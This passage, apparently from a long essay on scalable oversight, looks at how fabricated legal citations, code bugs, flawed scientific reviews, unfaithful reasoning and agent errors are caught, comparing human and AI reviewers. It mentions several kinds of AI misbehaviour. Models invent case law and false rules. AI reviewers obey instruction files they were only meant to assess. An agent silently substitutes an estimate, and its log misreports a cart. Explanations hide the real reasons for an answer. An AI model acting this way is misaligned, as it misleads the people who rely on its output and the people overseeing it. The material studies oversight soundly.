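The husband's appeal brief in *Shahid* contained an invented case, misused real ones and left out controlling law. It cited "Johnson v. Johnson, 285 Ga. 408 (2009)" to support a request for legal fees. The judges searched for this case by name, citation and supposed holding, and found nothing. The brief also relied on four decisions to answer the wife's argument about how she was served. Two seem to be invented, and the other two are real but unrelated to that argument.

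The fee request also left out the controlling law. The brief presented a Georgia statute as allowing fees for an appeal, but Georgia courts have held since 1991 that it does not. Watkins cited three state supreme court decisions confirming this, one of them from 2009, the same year as the invented case.

| Error | Check that exposes it | Who can do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation and compare the case name | A clerk, the opponent or a program | Usually free and quick, but some real cases need a second search |
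| Misread case | Read the decision and compare it with the claim | A lawyer, perhaps with an AI agent to pick out suspects | Reading time, and sometimes a database fee |
| Missing controlling case | Research the legal question again | A lawyer who knows the field, the opponent or the judge | From a short search to most of the original research |

### Looking up the citation

Free Law Project, a nonprofit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. A visitor can paste in a citation and see the case it belongs to. Hicks explains that developers can check every citation in a brief at once against more than 18 million in the database.

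The weakness of this check is that it flags real citations. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT. CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, or about 10%, although nearly all were presumably real. At that rate, if a brief has 100 citations and five are invented, the check will flag about 15, and about ten of those will be real. Someone then has to search for them elsewhere, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Canada has a free public database with nearly complete coverage of recent court decisions, which makes the same check much cheaper.

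The case name also has to match the citation. One model cited "995 F.2d 348" as a decision about grand jury subpoenas. The citation is real, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a program that checked only the numbers would accept it.

Fake opinions can even enter legal databases. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial services, took in the fake opinion's full text and added links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both removed the text within days.

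### Reading the decision

The two real but irrelevant cases in the *Shahid* brief would pass a lookup that confirms only that a case exists, and so would a real case cited for an invented holding. Checking quotations helps only if the brief quotes something. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotes but left the false statements of law in the brief. To catch these errors, a reader has to compare each statement of law with the decision cited for it.

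AI agents can do some of this reading. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 statements of case holdings written by older models. They tested AI agents with access to CourtListener and the web on 390 of these items. The table shows an agent using GPT-5, which had the highest overall catch rate, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, whose flags were most often right.

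| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, invented citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Catch rate, wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Catch rate, altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Catch rate, misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Catch rate, wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Share of flags that were right | 40.8% | 76.1% |

The perfect score on invented citations probably overstates performance, because the researchers made those citations from series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". By contrast, "285 Ga. 408" has the form of a genuine Georgia citation. The scores on page numbers are poor partly because many of the database's free copies of opinions have no page numbers.

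The results on misstated content matter most for lawyers. The GPT-5 agent missed about one in six of these errors, and more than half of all its flags were wrong, a share that would rise in filings with fewer errors. An agent like this could help a lawyer decide which cases to read first, but it is not good enough to replace reading them. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. The agent was also slow, taking 15 steps on average for excerpts that typically had two citations, while the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations.

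The study did not measure how many misstated holdings lawyers catch. The agents did find more than ten small human mistakes in the original briefs that the filing lawyers had missed, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

### Searching for what is missing

None of the five error types in that study is a missing authority. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that reviewing a filing cannot deal with missing authorities "even in principle". A reviewer can check a fabricated citation or a misstated holding against the record but, as with clinical notes, nothing in the text points to what is missing. On this argument, a lawyer can find a missing decision only by redoing the work that the AI tool was meant to do, which goes beyond even a careful review of the output. Williams's example is "jurisdictional slippage", a New York judge's term for problems such as AI-written filings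 that ignore the appeal decisions binding on the local court.

The argument is correct for a reviewer who has only the filing. But that reviewer couldn't confirm that *Johnson v. Johnson* is invented either, because this also requires an outside source. The two errors differ because the reviewer can start looking from a citation.

A filing sometimes contains a starting point for finding missing authorities too. The fee request in *Shahid* named the statute, and a search for appeal decisions about that statute would probably have turned up the settled rule. Lawyers can also look up a real case from the brief in a *citator*, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated a case, and this can lead them to a missing decision that overturned it. Commercial citators require a subscription, and Free Law Project is building a free one. So a reviewer doesn't always have to repeat all the research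 to find a missing authority, but may have to when the brief has overlooked a whole line of argument.

A more thorough check is to have someone research the question without seeing the brief, then compare the two sets of authorities. This resembles listing the facts in a consultation before checking the note, but there is far more law to search than transcript to read. Williams points out that software that sorts documents for a lawsuit works on a fixed collection, so lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant documents it found. Nobody has a complete list of the authorities a brief should contain, so measuring how often reviewers catch missing ones would probably take a planted-error study, with controlling cases deleted from sound briefs.

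Courts also have a reviewer that clinics lack, the opposing lawyer, who researches the same question independently and has a strong incentive to find decisions that hurt the other side. The reply can therefore reveal an omission that rereading the filing would not. Debate between AI models is an attempt to reproduce this arrangement.

The Georgia cases only partly support relying on opponents to catch errors. In *Shahid* the wife's side caught the invented cases, but the opinion credits only the court with finding the missing law on fees. Opponents also have no reason to point out an authority that would help the other side. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The opponent benefits from these mistakes, so the client's own lawyer has to find them. Comparing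 the new brief with the earlier filings would catch some of the dropped arguments.

Some opposing parties have no lawyer, and others may have used the same model and missed the same court decision. Those who do check the other side's work bear the cost of checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) lists court filings among the fields where AI could increase submissions faster than institutions can add reviewers.

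### What courts now require

Most of the new rules are about invented cases. The UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This clearly covers invented cases, but "accurately cited" might cover a misstated holding or might only mean that the name, volume and page are right. The rule doesn't cover cases the filing omits, because it applies only to authorities the filing identifies.

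Since June 2026, judges in New York have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI for a filing to "carefully review" it and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". By signing, they certify that they did the review. A careful review ought to include reading the cited cases, so this rule probably covers misread authorities better than Florida's does. It doesn't require anyone to search for missing ones. Where a judge adopts it, the rule also binds people who represent themselves, many of whom have no access to Westlaw or Lexis.

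The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is broader. It advises lawyers to verify AI output in proportion to the tool and the task, and accepts less checking where earlier tests give a reasonable basis for trusting the results. In principle this covers invented, misread and missing authorities. But Williams points out that lawyers lack the error rates they would need to apply it. A firm that had tested a tool only for invented cases could easily overestimate its ability to find all the relevant ones.

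The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which predates generative AI, comes closest to covering missing authorities. It bars lawyers from knowingly withholding controlling authority that is directly against their client and that the opponent has not disclosed. A lawyer who doesn't know about a decision because the model missed it has not broken that rule.

Some judges make misread cases easier to catch. Liu and colleagues describe a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard citations without an exact page number. With a page number, a clerk can check a claim against one page instead of a whole opinion.

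Verification rules work only if lawyers follow them. Williams describes a 2026 Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy of independently verifying AI output and one of its lawyers filed invented material anyway. In *Payne*, the Supreme Court of Georgia barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the trial court's new order. It also urged judges to review proposed orders keeping in mind that AI may have written them. A judge who has to write the order is more likely to research the law independently, and might find a decision that both sides missed.

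## What human and AI reviewers each find in code

Programmers have a check that doctors and lawyers mostly lack, the *test*, which is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A test covers only the cases that someone thought of, so many teams also have another person read each change before it goes into the product. That reviewer might find a detail error, such as a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to", or an omission, such as code that never deals with an empty file. AI reviewers now do the same job in many of the same projects, so researchers can compare what human and AI reviewers find.

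### OpenAI's critic experiment

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, which works badly if the raters can't tell good code from bad. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues therefore trained a second model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Their work was an early practical test of scalable oversight.

The team needed code with known bugs, so it paid contractors to add them. A contractor took an answer from ChatGPT, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractor then checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The team did not enforce this requirement strictly, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

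Models then wrote critiques of the altered code, and contractors rated the critiques, partly on whether they caught the inserted bug. The team trained a *reward model* to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to look for.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors, had a median of five years' Python experience, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

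But the critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. These teams caught more bugs than people working alone, and their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. The teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did, though still more than people alone. This is probably because contractors deleted the critic's comments more often than they added new ones. They could run the code, and checking whether a reported bug is real usually takes less work than finding one.

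The experiment used short code samples, mostly in Python, and the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than ChatGPT's own. The results therefore provide little evidence about what people and AI critics would each find in a large program.

### Reviewers that can run the code

AI reviewers in 2026 can open a whole project, run its tests and write new ones. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review proposed fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. At the high effort setting, a typical review took about 50 seconds, and the average cost was 12 cents. Human review has become a bottleneck. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per change rose by 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily.

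*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now replace human inspection altogether because they detect the same categories of defect as people, have access to the full file, tests and history while reviewing, and can fix a problem and retest the code without waiting for anyone.

The Django experiment suggests that this is premature. AI agents had written all 90 fixes, and every one had passed an ordinary set of tests. Shen and colleagues judged 55 wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort caught 55% of the wrong fixes and flagged 6% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1.7. No other model or setting in the study caught more. The model is useful as an extra check, but a team that relied on it alone would accept nearly half of the wrong fixes. The study had no human reviewers, so people might have done no better.

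Reviewers who detect the same categories of defect don't necessarily find the same defects. For example, two reviewers can both report "correctness errors" without ever reporting the same one.

### Different faults

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' opening comments either reported a defect or suggested an improvement. People mostly did the same, but when they reviewed code by other people, 31% of their opening comments were questions about what the code was for or why its author had written it that way. Before suggesting anything, one reviewer asked why a change removed a component. Questions like this can reveal fabricated reasoning, because the author has to give a reason that the reviewer can examine.

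Developers adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that agents suggested. The agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted roughly 14,500 from each group. Developers may ignore a bot more readily than a colleague, so the low rate doesn't prove that the agents were usually wrong. But someone has to read the agents' other 73,000 suggestions or decide to skip them. The adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code than the adopted human ones.

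The contrast is sharper in reviews of *agent instruction files*, which tell a coding agent how to work in a particular project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 proposed changes that modified these files. They sorted the reviewers' comments into 16 kinds of concern without knowing who had written them. "Completeness", meaning that the file lacked something the agent needed, made up 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments. Formatting made up 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments.

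These are shares of what reviewers chose to write about, and an AI reviewer might be able to spot missing rules but rarely mention them. So the researchers gave 446 of the changes to three AI reviewers, each with access to the full project, and compared their comments with 1,912 concerns raised by people. Codex raised 1.3% of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together, the three raised 6.9%.

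| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments | Human concerns recovered by the best AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% | 27 of 648 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% | 10 of 199 |
| The content has no value | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1 of 146 |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5 of 98 |
| A command or link will not work | 5.1% | 8.2% | 9 of 134 |
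| The file contradicts itself or the project | 4.5% | 11.6% | 8 of 111 |
| Formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% | 2 of 76 |

Two human judges read each AI review and counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a continuous passage that raised the same concern in the same direction. The passage could use different wording or propose a different remedy, but praise or a neutral description did not count. The AI reviewers got no credit for valid problems that human reviewers had not raised. Effort also affected the scores, since nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters.

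AI reviewers in ordinary use wrote about formatting far more than people did, yet the best of the three tools recovered only 2 of the 76 formatting concerns that people had raised. The tools can detect formatting problems, so they probably mentioned different ones. A second human reviewer might also have mentioned different ones, but Yang and colleagues did not test that. The low totals show that these tools do not reproduce a human review, but they are weaker evidence that the tools cannot detect the problems people find.

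Results on instruction files may also not apply to program code. Nobody can run a test to find out whether "never edit this folder" is a good rule. An AI reviewer may also load the file as its own instructions, and in several cases the reviewers obeyed the rules they were supposed to assess. For ordinary code, Yang and colleagues cite the c-CRAB benchmark, on which single tools scored 20–32% and four tools together scored 41.5%.

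*PROBE*, a test on program code, also found a mismatch. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked agents to find bugs in the old copies. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the listed bugs.

Most of what the agents reported was not on the list, but that did not make it wrong. A panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed 84% of these other findings. A person who graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with 93% of those that both had been able to decide. (Maintainers will go on fixing old bugs for years, so even a perfect imitator of them would have had only 26–47% of its findings on the list.)

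Wrong arithmetic or comparisons in a single expression made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that had no branch for a kind of input it was supposed to accept (18.0% of fixes, 7.7% of findings) and lookup tables with missing entries (5.1% of fixes, 0.7% of findings). This partly fits AI judges' weakness on omissions in clinical notes, but the agents also reported more missing resets and more unhandled extreme values than maintainers fixed, and both are omissions too.

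The difference may also come from how the bugs were found. Maintainers hear from users, while the agents mostly read the code. The bugs maintainers fixed were more often ones that appeared only in a particular environment or that someone had to see on a screen. An agent that used the software as a customer does might find more of them.

When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to check a whole project in one session, it found under 1% of the listed bugs. Splitting the project into small groups of files, with a separate session for each, raised that share roughly tenfold. A narrower question made the search more thorough, as it did when looking for missing facts one at a time in the clinical notes.

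### Something to check against

Yang and colleagues propose that AI reviewers can catch faults that can be checked against something external, such as a test, a specification or a known fact, but that a person is still needed for faults that require a judgement about what the software, or the file, ought to do. If an instruction file and the project's settings name different versions of a tool, anyone can find the mismatch by comparing them. An example of the second kind is a maintainer's objection to a new file whose contents may all have been true: "I don't think this does anything useful, it just lists dependencies."

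The paper's own results fit this line only loosely. As the line predicts, the best reviewer recovered 7% of the contradictions and under 1% of the complaints about worthless content. But it also recovered 5% of the objections that a rule should not exist, a higher share than for formatting complaints. None of the three reviewers recovered any of the 38 complaints about invented content, such as a reference to a folder that had never existed, although a reviewer with the whole project can easily check whether a folder exists.

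The Django experiment supports the idea better. Each wrong fix came with the bug report it was supposed to resolve, so Shen and colleagues could ask whether the report required the behaviour that the fix got wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort caught five of the six wrong fixes where the report did require it, and 15 of the 32 where it did not. The difference is only suggestive, because the first group is tiny and a single model sorted the cases.

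Across all the models and settings, reviewers accepted a wrong fix 290 times, and in 111 of those written reviews they described the defect that made it wrong. They may have decided that the bug report didn't ask for anything better, and in some cases they may have been right. Because these reviewers had already described the defect, more searching would not have changed their verdicts, but a clear statement of the required behaviour might have.

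Such a statement can be written as an *executable specification*, a description of what the software must do that a computer can run as a test. For example, if ten items are shown five to a page, the test might check that the second page shows items six to ten. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments comparing such specifications with AI reviewers. In the first, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a search loop that stops too early or a mistake about leap years. It caught every bug in every run without any specification.

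The second experiment used rules from particular trades. At first, the comments in the code happened to state the correct rule, so Claude only had to compare the two. Zietsman noticed this and made the comments neutral. Claude still caught three of the five bugs every time, probably because the code contained clues, such as a fixed 365-day year in an insurance calculation. But it never caught the bug in a function that estimated interest rates linearly where bond traders use a logarithmic method. The code was tidy and did what it appeared to do. In all five runs, Claude questioned the order of the data instead and declared the function correct.

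The accident with the comments is probably the most useful part of the experiment, because it shows that whether a reviewer catches a bug can depend on whether anyone has written down the rule it breaks where the reviewer can see it. So a team can often make a bug easier to catch by stating the rule, and a person who knows the trade may be more useful writing rules than reading code.

The specifications caught every planted bug because their author wrote them knowing where the bugs were. Real specifications miss cases, cannot catch a requirement that was wrong from the start, and are poorly suited to faults that appear only under particular timing or when a network partly fails. Zietsman would keep AI review mainly for structural problems that no one has turned into a rule, such as a half-finished move from one design to another. That seems too narrow, because Claude caught all the textbook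 bugs unaided and agents find many real bugs that maintainers have not fixed.

### When a second model has the same blind spot

A team that doesn't want to write specifications might instead add a second AI reviewer from a different company. Zietsman's third experiment shows a case where this could work. Four AI reviewers each reviewed a function five times that calculates how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston engines, but the code swapped the two. Claude, Codex and Amazon Q missed the error every time, and Claude wrongly stated in all five runs that the swapped figures were the official rule. Gemini caught the error every time, so adding it as a second reviewer would have fixed the problem.

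No combination of the four reviewers would have caught the error in a function that checked medical codes. The function accepted codes for the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which official guidelines prohibit. All four reviewers missed this in all 20 runs, most likely because none of them knew the rule. Two reviewers with different training will still miss the same error if neither has the knowledge needed to catch it. Every model would presumably miss violations of a company's unpublished policies for the same reason.

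*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on 30 documents and pieces of code with five planted errors in each. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written them all. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. This matches the earlier invented example of reviewers A and B, in which a partner who catches different errors adds more than a copy of the first reviewer.

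However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session, so using a different model was not enough by itself. Song also excluded one set of Claude's review records and could not confirm that all of them were unedited, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

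Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers often catch the same errors. In the Django experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong fixes and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29. If their catches had been independent, about 14 fixes would have been rejected by both. They both rejected 22, so together they caught 34 instead of about 42. These models come from the same company, but *PROBE* found a similar pattern across companies. Another model found a listed bug 87% of the time when all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had found it, and 5% of the time when none had.

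Some of this overlap arises because some bugs are easier to find than others. But using better models may not reduce it. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in which larger and more accurate models made more similar mistakes. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Reviewers of scientific papers

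Peer review of scientific papers can test these ideas outside software. Reviewers have to check calculations and sources, and judge whether a study was worth doing and did enough to support its conclusions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists rated 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all models from late 2025.

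The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2 and less for the other two models. But they rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as more significant. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's. This comparison may favor the AI reviewers because they could make at most five points per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. A reviewer who also lists small corrections will have a lower share of significant points, even if the major ones are just as good.

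The strengths and weaknesses the scientists described fit the dividing line fairly well. They most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods, and for opening the authors' code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long. Their most common complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but the expert considered the criticism irrelevant because researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material within their collaboration.

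Another common complaint does not fit this distinction. The AI reviewers often said that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the study described its correction and gave an equation for it. A reviewer can settle that by reading the paper. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to agents losing details when they run out of room and summarise what they have read. So an AI reviewer's claim that something is missing needs its own check, usually a quick search of the paper.

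The study also includes a human comparison, which was missing for instruction files. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's points, and a single AI reviewer raised about 27%. So human reviewers also tend not to repeat each other's criticisms, at least in science. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing that any human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

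The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of that gap probably comes from the AI reviewers' shorter lists, which leave fewer unrelated points to pair up. Still, replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would lose little variety, while replacing all three would lose a lot. The three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things a human reviewer had picked out, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time.

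## How people judge a model's written reasoning

Someone who doubts a reviewer's comment on code can usually run the code, but people who ask a model for advice often have only the answer and the reasoning that came with it. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps towards an answer, before answering. Users may see the steps themselves (the *reasoning trace*) or a summary, and a model can also write an explanation afterwards. A reviewer can read any of these, but some faults in reasoning leave no sign in the text.

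### Invalid steps, missing steps and false reasons

In an invented example, a student who plans four visits to a museum asks a model whether to buy an annual pass for $100 or pay at the door, where the standard ticket costs $30. The model writes, "Four visits cost $140, so the pass saves $40." This contains an *invalid step*. A careful reader can detect it from the text alone, because four times 30 is 120. (At that price the pass would still save $20, so bad reasoning doesn't always mean bad advice.)

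Now suppose the model writes, "Four visits cost $120, so the pass saves $20." The arithmetic is right, but the reasoning has a *missing step* because the model never checked which ticket price applies. Students pay $20 per visit, so four visits cost $80 and the pass would waste $20. A careful reader might notice that the reasoning assumes the standard price, but would need the museum's price list to tell whether that matters.

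An explanation can also be coherent without giving the real reasons for an answer. Suppose an adult plans three visits, which would cost $90, and mentions that her sister loves her own pass. The model recommends the pass, explaining that it lets her skip the queue and would pay for itself on a fourth visit. Both points are true. But when she asks again without mentioning her sister, the model recommends paying at the door. Nobody could tell from the first answer alone that the sister's opinion had influenced it, because the answer would read the same if the stated reasons had been the real ones. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it reflects what led to the answer.

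### What readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice flaws in reasoning about moral questions. They used 400 scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and explanations that led to a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They left some explanations sound and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 online participants saw one explanation and said whether it contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

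Participants caught 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps.

These results strengthen the case that people, like AI judges, find omissions harder to catch. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught both kinds of error at similar rates, but they didn't have the source material in front of them, as these participants did. Some participants may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to need stating, so the true gap between the two kinds of error could be smaller.

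People who agreed more with the verdict also trusted the system more (a correlation of 0.82). Those who missed a planted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 from people who read sound reasoning, while those who caught an error rated it at 1.99. Park and colleagues conclude that readers often judge reasoning by whether they agree with the verdict. The correlation is consistent with this, but participants answered the question about errors first, and spotting an error may itself have lowered their agreement and trust.

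Tone also influenced participants, who flagged 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording such as "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5% of those with confident wording such as "definitely". These figures seem to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have made people less likely to flag any explanation, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

AI judges had the same weakness, but their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They caught 31% of missing steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a prompt built around the types of error, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues did not test whether a more specific question would also help people.

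### Arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Answers to these problems are easier to mark right or wrong than moral verdicts. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but would struggle to solve most of the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

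The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or a list of points for and against it. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, someone who accepted every answer would score 50%.

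| Shown with the answer | Catch rate (wrong answers rejected) | False-alarm rate (right answers rejected) | d′ | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.6 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.4 | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.4 | 43.9% |
| Points for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.5 | 40.9% |

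Palod and colleagues conclude that only the points for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this. Measured by d′, people who read reasoning traces did about as well as those who saw the points for and against, but were more willing to accept answers. The group that saw no explanation had the highest false trust.

Participants who saw the points for and against rejected more wrong answers than any other group, which is valuable where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points between two groups could easily be chance.

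Arguments against an answer can also mislead. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible 200 answers to common-sense questions were, and their ratings moved when they read AI-written arguments for the answer, against it or both. If people can be swayed on everyday matters they already understand, a list of objections may well talk some of them out of a correct answer in physics. (One model wrote both lists in the exam study. In a debate, two models would also try to rebut each other.)

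Participants in the exam study also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the explanations in favour (83.0%), and for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the explanations in favour played no part in the reasoning of R1, the model that produced the answers. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterwards from just the question and the answer.

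Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. They accepted only 35.6% of those answers and judged 66.7% correctly, compared with 86.7% and 55.8% when they found the trace helpful. Confusing reasoning may be a warning sign, and a model that tidies up its reasoning for the reader could remove that sign.

### Formats that people prefer

A better layout might make faults easier to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Plain step-by-step reasoning works through a problem from start to finish. "Plan-and-Solve" makes a plan before carrying it out, and "Least-to-Most" splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. The researchers planted a single error in some of the reasoning traces, and participants had to pick out the faulty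 step or say there was none.

| Format | Chosen as overall favourite | False-alarm rate | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people rated best for checking reasoning produced the most false alarms. This is true of Least-to-Most, which received the most votes for locating errors and for encouraging critical evaluation. But plain step-by-step reasoning received the most votes for making errors easy to detect, 16 out of 50. People also located errors in Least-to-Most traces almost as well as in plain ones, so their high rating of it was largely justified.

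The false-alarm rates are based on very few cases. They are consistent with two false alarms among 26 correct plain traces and five among 24 correct Least-to-Most traces. The result for Plan-and-Solve is more worrying, because it was the overall favourite and participants located little more than half of its planted errors.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found a gap between how useful people find a format and how well they check answers with it. He had a model write its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps each one relied on. Eighty people judged answers to school mathematics problems, with the reasoning shown either in this format or as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Half of the answers were wrong.

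People who used the new format rated it easier than the ordinary one (6.09 out of 7, against 5.69) and more useful. But they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who read ordinary reasoning. This difference was not statistically significant, so the format may have had no effect on accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped. Only 13 of the 37 people who used the new format recognised any of the wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary reasoning. Schröppel suggests that length may be the reason, since the self-contained steps made the text about three times as long.

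A company that chose between these formats by asking its users would probably choose badly. It would need a planted-error study instead.

### Long records of an agent's actions

A trace is harder to check when it also records what an AI agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites for its user and shows its plan, each action and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

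In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Six were wrong because the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and used an estimate, and only three of those six participants noticed. In a food order, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the cart in the browser held two.

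Participants found the full trace repetitive and tiring to review. The second study therefore tested three shorter displays, with content the researchers wrote by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between displays, so their difficulty may explain some of the difference.

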